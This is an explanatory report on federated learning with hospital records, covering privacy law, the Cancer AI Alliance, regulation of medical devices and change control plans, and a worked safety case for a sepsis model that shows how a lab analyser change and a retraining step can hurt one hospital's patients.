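Whether the hospitals have to do any of this depends on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, it contains no personal data to erase. If not, the erasure request may extend to every partner's copy. The GDPR also has an exception for research that erasure would make impossible or seriously impair, and hospitals would probably rely on it if one withdrawal meant retraining at 20 sites. Before training starts, they should tell patients when it will become too late to withdraw.

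### Permits under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, creates a common procedure for "secondary use" of health records, meaning uses other than the patient's own care. It permits scientific research, which can include training and testing algorithms, and forbids other uses, such as advertising or decisions that exclude someone from insurance.

A research team will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. The body normally has three months to decide, can extend this by another three, and can grant a permit for up to ten years. Hospitals will then supply the records to a secure processing environment, a protected computer system where the team can work on them. The records will be anonymous if that is enough for the project, and coded otherwise.

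People can opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. Opting out keeps their records out of projects that receive a permit afterwards but does not affect projects that already have one. Countries may allow limited exceptions to the opt-out for public bodies with important public tasks.

The regulation came into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use will apply only from March 2029 for most kinds of data and from March 2031 for some others, including genomic data. Hospitals can arrange federations among themselves under the GDPR both before and after those dates.

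For federated learning, the main difficulty will be getting model updates out of the secure environment. The regulation has no separate rule for model parameters. It lets researchers download only non-personal data and requires the access body to review what they want to take out. Whether an update can leave will therefore depend on whether it counts as personal data, which is still unsettled.

Fröhlich and colleagues report that Finland's secure environments do not let model parameters enter or leave automatically, which prevents the Finnish records in them from being used in a federation. Even a fairly quick manual check would be a serious obstacle. CURIAL trained for 150 rounds of about 30 seconds each. If an official took one working day to review each round's export, training would take about seven months instead of a little over an hour.

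Access bodies could instead approve the software, the model and the size of the updates in advance, then let the approved program send them automatically. The European Commission is due to set technical requirements for the environments by March 2027, and those requirements would be a good place to allow this. Otherwise, ensembles and random forests will have an advantage, since each site has to export its model or trees only once.

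### HIPAA and de-identified records

HIPAA regulates both the use of records inside a hospital and their disclosure to others. Research on identifiable records generally needs either the patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. HIPAA no longer applies once a hospital de-identifies the records, which it can do in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and most dates, provided it does not know that the remaining information could identify someone, or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small.

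An American dataset can fall outside HIPAA if it is de-identified, but keeping it on site does not exempt it. European law is stricter, because coded records are still personal data for a hospital that keeps the key linking them to patients. HIPAA has no specific rule for model updates.

Some American hospitals are writing their own rules to fill such gaps. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, by Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, describes an approach from Oregon Health & Science University and NVIDIA. An AI committee and the head of information security rate each project's data and model as high or low risk. Identifiable patient data, genomes, large language models and anything that directly affects care count as high risk, while linear models and retrospective research count as low risk. High-risk projects receive a full review, and low-risk projects receive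 a quicker one. Bottomly and colleagues present the ratings as an illustration, not a validated tool. They also note that partner institutions often lack a shared way of making decisions, which one hospital's committee cannot fix alone.

### The Cancer AI Alliance

The Cancer AI Alliance has tried to settle such questions once for many studies. Fred Hutch in Seattle coordinates the alliance, and the other members are Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. They formed it in October 2024 and launched their federated platform, which covers over one million patients, on 1 October 2025. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Google and other technology partners have provided more than $40 million in money, technology and expertise.

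Jeff Leek, who founded the alliance, explains in Fred Hutch's *Sharing AI insights without sharing patient data* (2025) that each study between two centres used to need its own protocol and transfer agreement. Four centres make six pairs, so eight studies across all four could need up to 48 transfer agreements. The alliance has replaced these with what Dana-Farber calls a "unified technical, legal and governance structure".

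An institutional review board, the American form of ethics committee, approves the protocols under which researchers build models. A governing committee of representatives from the cancer centres sets the criteria for new alliance members, according to Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries* (2024). The announcement does not mention any patients on the committee. Each centre chose two of the eight pilot projects. Memorial Sloan Kettering expected to develop a full application process for its researchers in 2026, according to its *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)*.

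The centres keep de-identified records on their own part of the platform. According to Fred Hutch's description after the platform's launch, each centre in a study trains the shared model on about 70% of its patients and sends back the weights and performance measures. The centres then test the merged model on the other 30%. This is an internal test at four leading cancer centres, so it would not show how well the model works at a community hospital.

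The platform also lets researchers ask questions in plain language through an AI tool called Asta DataVoyager. It does not return answers based on fewer than five patients, the alliance's Brian Bot said in TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*. This minimum is sensible but would not be enough by itself. A researcher could ask how many of 20 patients on a rare drug survived, then ask again excluding everyone over 90, which leaves 19. Both answers would meet the minimum, but the difference between them would reveal whether the excluded patient survived. The platform would also have to detect overlapping questions or make the answers less exact.

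The projects cover different kinds of research. Fred Hutch wants to predict which patients with cancer in their bones would benefit from early radiotherapy, and is testing DataVoyager on the records of about 30,000 people with lung cancer. Dana-Farber is studying which patients respond to immunotherapy and which prostate cancers become aggressive. Johns Hopkins is training a language model to predict later diagnoses, treatments and test results, and is comparing how different hospitals treat rare brain tumours (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance*, 2025). The language model deserves the closest privacy review, because such models can memorise parts of their training data.

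All of this is research, and no project is known to have guided a patient's treatment. At the launch, Leek predicted that the platform would speed up discoveries "by up to tenfold", according to the Cancer AI Alliance's announcement. The clearest public result so far is a demonstration from October 2025 in which DataVoyager drew survival curves for two lung cancer drugs using all four centres' data. In a spring 2026 interview in The ASCO Post, *AI As Collaborator in Cancer Research and in Clinical Care*, Dana-Farber's Eliezer Van Allen described the questions that the projects address but gave no results. Asked whether patients would do better with AI support, he replied, "The honest answer is, I don't know." By late 2026, none of the eight projects appears to have published an accuracy figure.

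### A patient nobody asked

In 2025, Fred Hutch described the value of data from its "consenting patients". Simone Dekker, who works on the lung cancer project, later said it includes "all patients that ever walked into the hospital or the clinic". The two statements may describe different programmes, and US law allows research on de-identified records without consent, but a patient could still be surprised to learn that their records were included.

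Suppose a woman had surgery for lung cancer at one of the centres in 2016. She agreed to treatment, but nobody asked her about AI. Ten years later, the centre removes her name from her record and joins three other hospitals in training a model on it, using technology from large companies.

The best argument for going ahead without asking her is that requiring consent would leave some patients out of the data. Many lung cancer patients from 2016 have died, and others have moved. People who answer a letter also differ from those who don't. If a group makes up 10% of patients and agrees half as often as everyone else, it will make up about 5% of the training data, and the model may serve that group worse. Dekker values the data because they include older and sicker people whom clinical trials leave out. The risk to the woman is also small if her record stays at the hospital.

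On the other side, the patient gave her history to doctors so that they could treat her. In judging what people can reasonably expect, the EDPB considers their relationship with the organisation, the setting in which it collected the data, and what it told them. She could reasonably be surprised on all three counts. She might accept research by her own hospital but object to helping a technology company, and removing her name would not address that objection. If her tumour is rare, a few details might be enough to identify her. Once training is over, she may have no practical way to withdraw.

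For research like the alliance's, asking every patient for consent would probably do more harm than good, but telling them nothing is hard to defend. The centre could write to living patients, publish a plain description of each project and its commercial partners, and give people a few months to refuse before training starts. If 3% of the 30,000 lung cancer patients opted out, the study would lose 900 records, which should hardly affect a model for a common cancer. Three refusals could matter in a study of 30 people with a rare tumour, but those patients are also the easiest to identify and few enough to ask in person. The centre should tell patients again before selling the model or using it in care.

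## From shared model to medical device: safety cases, approval and monitoring

A hospital that has permission to train a model on its patients' records may still have no right to use that model in their care. Software that helps diagnose a patient or choose a treatment usually counts as a medical device, so someone has to produce evidence that it is safe enough, take legal responsibility for it and keep checking it after release.

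### How many federations go beyond simulation

Few federated models get near that stage. *Federated machine learning in healthcare* (Teo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 612 studies published up to August 2023 and classed 5.2% of them, about 32, as real-life applications. Most of the rest were proofs of concept. The 2026 review *Federated learning in healthcare* found 25 real-world deployments among 772 papers, or 3.2%.

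The later review covered more recent years but found fewer deployments even in absolute numbers, so the two teams must have searched or counted differently. The lower figure therefore does not mean that deployments are becoming rarer. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2026 review used only PubMed, a medical database, while Teo's team also covered engineering journals.

Both reviews appear to separate real federations from simulated ones, and neither percentage measures use in patient care. A real federation can produce a model that no clinician ever uses, as EXAM seems to have done, so the share of studies that led to a model in routine care must be smaller.

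The 2026 review concludes that the obstacles are mainly organisational and technical infrastructure rather than algorithms, because real deployments generally performed almost as well as centralised models. That comparison cannot include EXAM or FeTS, which had no pooled model. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (2024) judges the vast majority of studies unsuitable for clinical use because of flawed methods or bias. Both could be right, since connecting hospitals is difficult and many of the published models would be unsuitable for clinical use even if it were easy.

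Lists of authorised devices also do not show how many were trained with federated learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the name, maker, date and medical specialty of each AI device it authorises, but not how the maker trained the model. Each device's public summary focuses on intended use and test results, and companies may leave out trade secrets. Searching the summaries for "federated" would therefore give only a minimum count, and would rarely show how many hospitals supplied data, how their records differed, or whether any hospital had dropped out.

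### American review and planned changes

The FDA has no separate route for federated models. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

The FDA's general advice is that test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. The usual federated test, in which every hospital holds back a fifth of its own patients, does not meet this standard. FeTS had six outside sites and would come closer. EXAM had three, but nearly all the useful evidence came from one of them. A consortium that recruits every willing hospital for training may have no outside sites left for the test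 a regulator wants.

Updates raise a further problem, because a significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get certain changes authorised in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on these plans. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change;
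- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with pass marks fixed beforehand;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The maker can release the change without asking the FDA again if it follows the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

A plan for a federated model could cover retraining on newer records from the same hospitals, for the same kind of patient and the same use. It could also cover adding a training hospital if it specified the conditions that hospital has to meet. A general statement that the model will keep learning would not be enough. A plan cannot change the model's intended use, and extending the model from adults to children would probably do so.

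Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that a predetermined change control plan may cover changes made everywhere or only at certain sites. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, a forum of the world's device regulators, makes the same distinction between global and local changes. It adds that some countries may not allow local changes, some do not accept these plans at all, and regulators may find site-specific proposals hard to review while such proposals are new.

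FDA's broader guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It describes what a submission should contain on data management, validation, monitoring and cybersecurity. It also includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model and its performance, which could make public summaries more informative. An earlier FDA list gave the final version second-tier priority, but on 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, and companies may meet the legal requirements in other ways.

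### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its errors could cause. A sepsis model, whose errors could contribute to a death, would probably fall into one of the top two classes. An independent assessor called a notified body would have to examine it before sale.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need assessment by a notified body. Horst, Loustalot and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for the Swiss, Danish and American regulators, note in *Federated learning: a privacy-preserving approach to data-centric regulatory cooperation* that the act has no explicit rules on federated learning, but a system trained this way can still be high-risk.

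The act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The maker does not have to hold a copy of the data, so it could in principle comply by having each hospital check its own records under a common procedure. However, the act entitles the notified body to full access to the training data where its assessment requires this, if necessary through a remote connection. A hospital that joined a federation to keep its records from outsiders may therefore have to give the notified body access to them.

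As adopted in 2024, the act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028, and a month later it proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the act that applies the duties directly. A maker planning a release around either date would first need to check the text in force. The act also has its own version of a change plan. If a system keeps learning, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment do not trigger a new one.

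In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under separate rules but also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. The MHRA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out five principles agreed with the American and Canadian regulators. These principles describe a good plan but do not by themselves give anyone a legal right to use one.

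The NHS in England has two safety standards of its own, DCB0129 for the maker of a health IT system and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs it. Each requires a clinical safety case, so a hospital has to argue that the system is safe on its own wards and cannot simply file the maker's document.

### Who the manufacturer is

Data protection law can make several hospitals jointly responsible for training, but device law places responsibility on one manufacturer. In the EU, this is whoever makes a device, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. The share of patient data each party contributed does not matter, so the company whose name is on the product is responsible for it even if hospitals supplied all the data.

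Five hospitals that want to release a model therefore have to choose a company, one of themselves or a new joint body to act as the manufacturer. American rules define a manufacturer more broadly, to include anyone who designs or processes a finished device. They generally treat component suppliers differently, and a hospital that only trains on its own records is probably closest to a component supplier.

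European hospitals can make devices for their own patients without involving a notified body if they meet certain conditions, including that they do not transfer the device to another legal entity. This condition is hard for a federation to meet, because several entities produce the global model and each receives it from the others or from a server. A hospital that took no part in training could not rely on the exemption, because it would be receiving a device that others had made.

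The United States has a similar debate. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated. Such rules might cover a federation of university hospitals, but might not cover a community hospital that later adopted their model.

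A hospital that adopts a shared model can also become its manufacturer without intending to. In the EU, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. Fine-tuning the model on local patient data could count as such a modification, even if data scientists consider it routine. It is safer for the manufacturer to include local tuning in its authorised design and approve each tuned model.

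The manufacturer has to hold the evidence, even about records it cannot collect. It can require each hospital to supply a signed description of its patients and labels, the results of agreed data checks, the exact software version it ran and the findings of an outside audit. The contract should also fix how long the hospital keeps its training file. EU manufacturers must keep their technical documents for at least ten years after the last device goes on sale, and a data check is much less useful if the hospital deleted the data a month later. Patients' erasure requests will sometimes prevent the hospital from keeping the whole file, so the manufacturer should at least be able to show what it contained when the model was trained.

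### A safety case in six stages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case while developing a model. Each of its six stages produces evidence and an argument linking that evidence to a safety claim.

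Before the first stage, somebody has to identify what could go wrong in the whole system of patients, staff and software. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends structured techniques for this. One technique is to consider what would happen if each step of a process came early, came late, went wrong or did not happen. The supplement also recommends involving clinicians from the start, since engineers alone are unlikely to find all the hazards.

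In an invented example, a company coordinates the training of a sepsis model at five hospitals, A to E, and plans to install it at a sixth, F. Hospital E is a cancer centre. The model uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate each adult's risk of developing sepsis within a day of admission. If the estimate is 10% or more, a nurse receives an alert and calls a doctor.

| AMLAS stage | Evidence for the sepsis model | What federation makes harder |
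|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | A description of the wards, the staff and what follows an alert | The hospitals respond to alerts differently |
| 2. Requirements | Minimum sensitivity, a limit on false alerts, calibration, a rule for missing results | The hospitals must agree on one set or justify local exceptions |
| 3. Data | Checks that records are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | The company cannot look at the records |
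| 4. Training | A record of the design choices, settings and every round | Hospitals miss rounds, and secure aggregation hides their updates |
| 5. Verification | Tests on patients who played no part in training | The best evidence must come from hospitals outside the federation |
| 6. Deployment | A test of the whole system at F, and a plan for monitoring it | The company may have neither staff nor data there |

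The obvious hazard is that the model misses a patient with sepsis and staff are reassured by the lack of an alert. The model may also send so many false alerts that nurses stop responding. If a blood result arrives late, the software may fill the gap with a normal value, which lowers the patient's score. The company derives requirements for the model from these hazards. The model must catch at least 80% of sepsis cases at every hospital, at least one alert in six must be correct, and it must report "no score" when a key result is missing.

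NHS Digital warns that a high overall score can hide poor performance on rare forms of a disease. In this example, many of E's patients are having chemotherapy, which suppresses white blood cells, so infection may not raise their white cell count as it usually would. The company should set a separate minimum score for these patients, even though they are a small share of the total.

Federation causes the most difficulty in Stage 3. The supplement suggests that clinicians judge whether the data are good enough, but here five separate teams have to do so, each seeing only its own hospital's records. It also warns against assuming that past records from the right hospital are unbiased, because changes in staff, equipment and procedures have all affected them. Sepsis labels that depend on antibiotic orders would also vary with each hospital's prescribing habits.

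A common checking program and an outside audit of sampled cases would help, but the safety case should state that nobody has searched all the records together. The company can compensate with more testing at stage 5, possibly using federated evaluation at several outside hospitals.

The makers Laher and colleagues interviewed already did some of this. The mammogram company ran its current model at each new site and recalibrated it with local data if necessary. But neither company derived requirements for the model from hazards in the wider system. Doing so is the part of AMLAS that would have changed their practice most. One company also expected engineers to see safety work as a distraction from their main job.

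At hospital F, the company runs the model silently on 3,000 admissions, of whom 120 develop sepsis. The model detects 102 of them, or 85%, and wrongly flags 346 other patients, so 23% of its alerts are correct. As point estimates, both results meet the requirements, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 78% to 90%, so the true figure could be below 80%. To get the whole interval above 80%, the company would need about 250 sepsis cases, or more than 6,000 admissions. It has to decide before it sees the result whether the whole interval must be above 80% or only the estimate.

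Before the model goes live, the company and F also have to divide the work of monitoring it. NHS Digital advises asking for clear evidence from any maker that says it can monitor safety without the hospital's help. Such a claim would be especially doubtful for a federated model, since the company has set up its system to avoid seeing patients' records.

### A new laboratory analyser

A year later, F's laboratory replaces the analyser that measures lactate, a substance that often rises in severe sepsis. The new machine reads 0.5 millimoles per litre lower than the old one. Suppose the model works like a logistic regression and each extra millimole per litre doubles the odds of sepsis. Then the change multiplies every patient's odds by

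2^(−0.5) ≈ 0.71

A patient with a 12% risk on the old machine has odds of 0.136. On the new machine the odds are 0.096, a risk of 8.8%. This is below the 10% threshold, so the nurse receives no alert.

Every patient's predicted odds shrink by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change and monitoring AUROC alone would miss the fault. A calibration check would reveal it, because the model now predicts about 30 cases per 1,000 admissions while 40 occur.

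Even a calibration check takes time to show that a model is predicting too few cases. If hospital F admits 1,000 patients a month and the model predicts 30 cases, chance alone could easily produce anything from 20 to 40. If 40 cases occur every month, the total after three months is 120 against a predicted 90, which is hard to put down to chance. By then the model will have missed patients it should have caught.

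Watching the inputs is much faster. If lactate readings vary between patients with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 100 patients has a standard error of 0.1, so a drop of 0.5 stands out within a few days. Inputs can shift for harmless reasons, such as a milder winter, so staff would still have to find the cause. NHS Digital recommends setting a safety requirement for such drift at stage 2 and showing at stage 6 how the system meets it.

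The simplest protection is a rule that the laboratory must warn the model's local supervisor before it changes equipment. Laboratories commonly run the same samples on the old and new machines before they switch, and that comparison would reveal the 0.5 difference on the first day. F could then add 0.5 to each new reading before it reaches the model, much as the Toronto team restored its kidney model by converting image files. A careful manufacturer would include such conversions in its change control plan as local changes, with a limit on their size and a minimum number of paired samples.

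### Retraining that helps four hospitals and harms one

Suppose instead that nobody makes the comparison. The company sees the poor calibration at F, invites F to join the federation and retrains the model on recent records from all six hospitals. F's file mixes readings from both machines without recording which machine produced each one. Lactate is now a less reliable guide there, so the retrained model gives it less weight and relies more on the white cell count. The company tests the old and new versions on the same recent patients.

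| Hospital | Sepsis cases | Caught by old version | Caught by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 246 (82%) | 255 (85%) |
| B | 250 | 205 (82%) | 215 (86%) |
| C | 200 | 166 (83%) | 172 (86%) |
| D | 150 | 126 (84%) | 126 (84%) |
| E (cancer centre) | 50 | 42 (84%) | 36 (72%) |
| F | 100 | 70 (70%) | 84 (84%) |
| All | 1,050 | 855 (81%) | 888 (85%) |

Overall sensitivity rises from 81% to 85%, and four hospitals benefit. At hospital E, sensitivity falls by 12 percentage points because the white cell count is a poor sign of infection in patients having chemotherapy. If the change control plan set a pass mark only for the average, the company could install this version everywhere without telling a regulator first.

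The usual significance test would not necessarily stop it. Suppose the new version misses seven E patients that the old one caught, and catches one that the old one missed. An exact test on those eight patients gives a p-value of 0.07, and a hurried team might report no significant difference. But the test has little power with 50 cases, so the burden of proof should be on the company. The plan could require it to show that a new version is no more than, say, five points worse at each hospital. A small hospital might then have to collect cases for longer, or pool test results with similar hospitals, before it can accept an update.

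IMDRF expects acceptance criteria to be statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and expects each plan to include a way to block any change that fails them. For a federated model, this should mean testing each change separately at every hospital that uses the model, and blocking it wherever it fails.

With such a block in place, the company could install the new version at A, B, C, D and F and leave E on the old one. A, B and C would together catch 25 more of the cases in the table, and E would lose nothing. Unless the plan allowed for different versions at different sites, the company would probably need a new submission. It would also have to maintain and monitor two versions, and fix any security fault in both. Alternatively, it could correct F's lactate readings and keep the old version everywhere, which would be simpler but would give up the gains at A, B and C.

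### Releasing a version and taking it back

In *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) propose a way to manage releases of new model versions. For every training round, the federation would record which hospitals took part, the software and privacy settings, the method of combining updates, the results at each site and who approved the model. Each new version would go to a small group of hospitals first. If performance dropped, the system would return to the last approved version. Gorkhali and Shrestha drew the scheme from published research and did not test it in a working federation.

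The pilot needs to include the hospital whose patients differ most from the rest, even though that hospital is likely to be small and slow to produce results. A trial at only hospitals A and B would have gone well and given the company false confidence.

Gorkhali and Shrestha also suggest pausing a hospital that repeatedly fails local validation or sends abnormal updates. This makes sense for a broken data feed, but applying the rule mechanically would remove E from training, and the next version would have even fewer cancer patients to learn from. Before a hospital is paused, somebody has to establish whether its data are faulty or its patients are different.

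Rollback, which means returning to an old version, would work at E if the company had already installed the new one there. It would not work at F, because the old version failed there when the laboratory changed its analyser, and restoring it would bring the missed cases back. The safe combination at F is the old model with corrected lactate readings, which can be restored only if it has been recorded. This is why Gorkhali and Shrestha want a version number for each hospital's data preparation as well as for the model.

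F also needs a way to work without a model. NHS Digital asks for fail-safes and contingencies that are ready to use. On the wards, this means nurses can still screen for sepsis by hand and everyone knows when the alerts are off. If staff have relied on alerts for a year, the hospital should practise working without them before it has to.

Users need to know which version they have. The FDA recommends that the labelling of a device with a change control plan mention the plan and describe the changes the maker has made under it. IMDRF adds that labelling should leave out planned changes not yet made. Otherwise, a doctor at E could read about the improved sensitivity of a version that E does not use and trust the alerts too much.

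### Reporting a missed patient

Suppose the model gives no alert for a patient at F who dies of sepsis during the weeks when the lactate readings were too low. In the EU, the manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if the patient died. Great Britain now has similar limits. In the United States, a hospital has ten working days to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about a death that a device may have contributed to. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report.

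These periods start only when somebody suspects the device. A nurse may complain about a false alert, but a failure to alert can go unnoticed because the patient's doctors may see only a fast-moving infection. Hospital F should therefore look up the model's score for every patient who dies of sepsis or goes to intensive care with it, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. This requires storing the inputs, score, threshold and model version for each prediction.

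Federation makes the death harder to investigate. The company doesn't have the patient's record, and F, which does, may not understand the model, so they will have to cooperate. The other five hospitals need to hear about the fault quickly, since one of them may be about to buy the same analyser. The contract should require F to share enough detail for the company to reproduce the error, and the company to warn every hospital that uses the model, including those that didn't help train it.

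Regulators have similar difficulty sharing their own incident reports, which contain patients' details and trade secrets. Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, has an AI tool, TRICIA, that assesses the risk in reports of serious device incidents. Horst and colleagues propose improving it through federated learning with other agencies, and tested this with the FDA and the Danish Medicines Agency on synthetic reports. They found that agencies may want different predictions from the same kind of report. For example, one might want to predict how badly a patient could be hurt, and another how likely the incident is to happen again.
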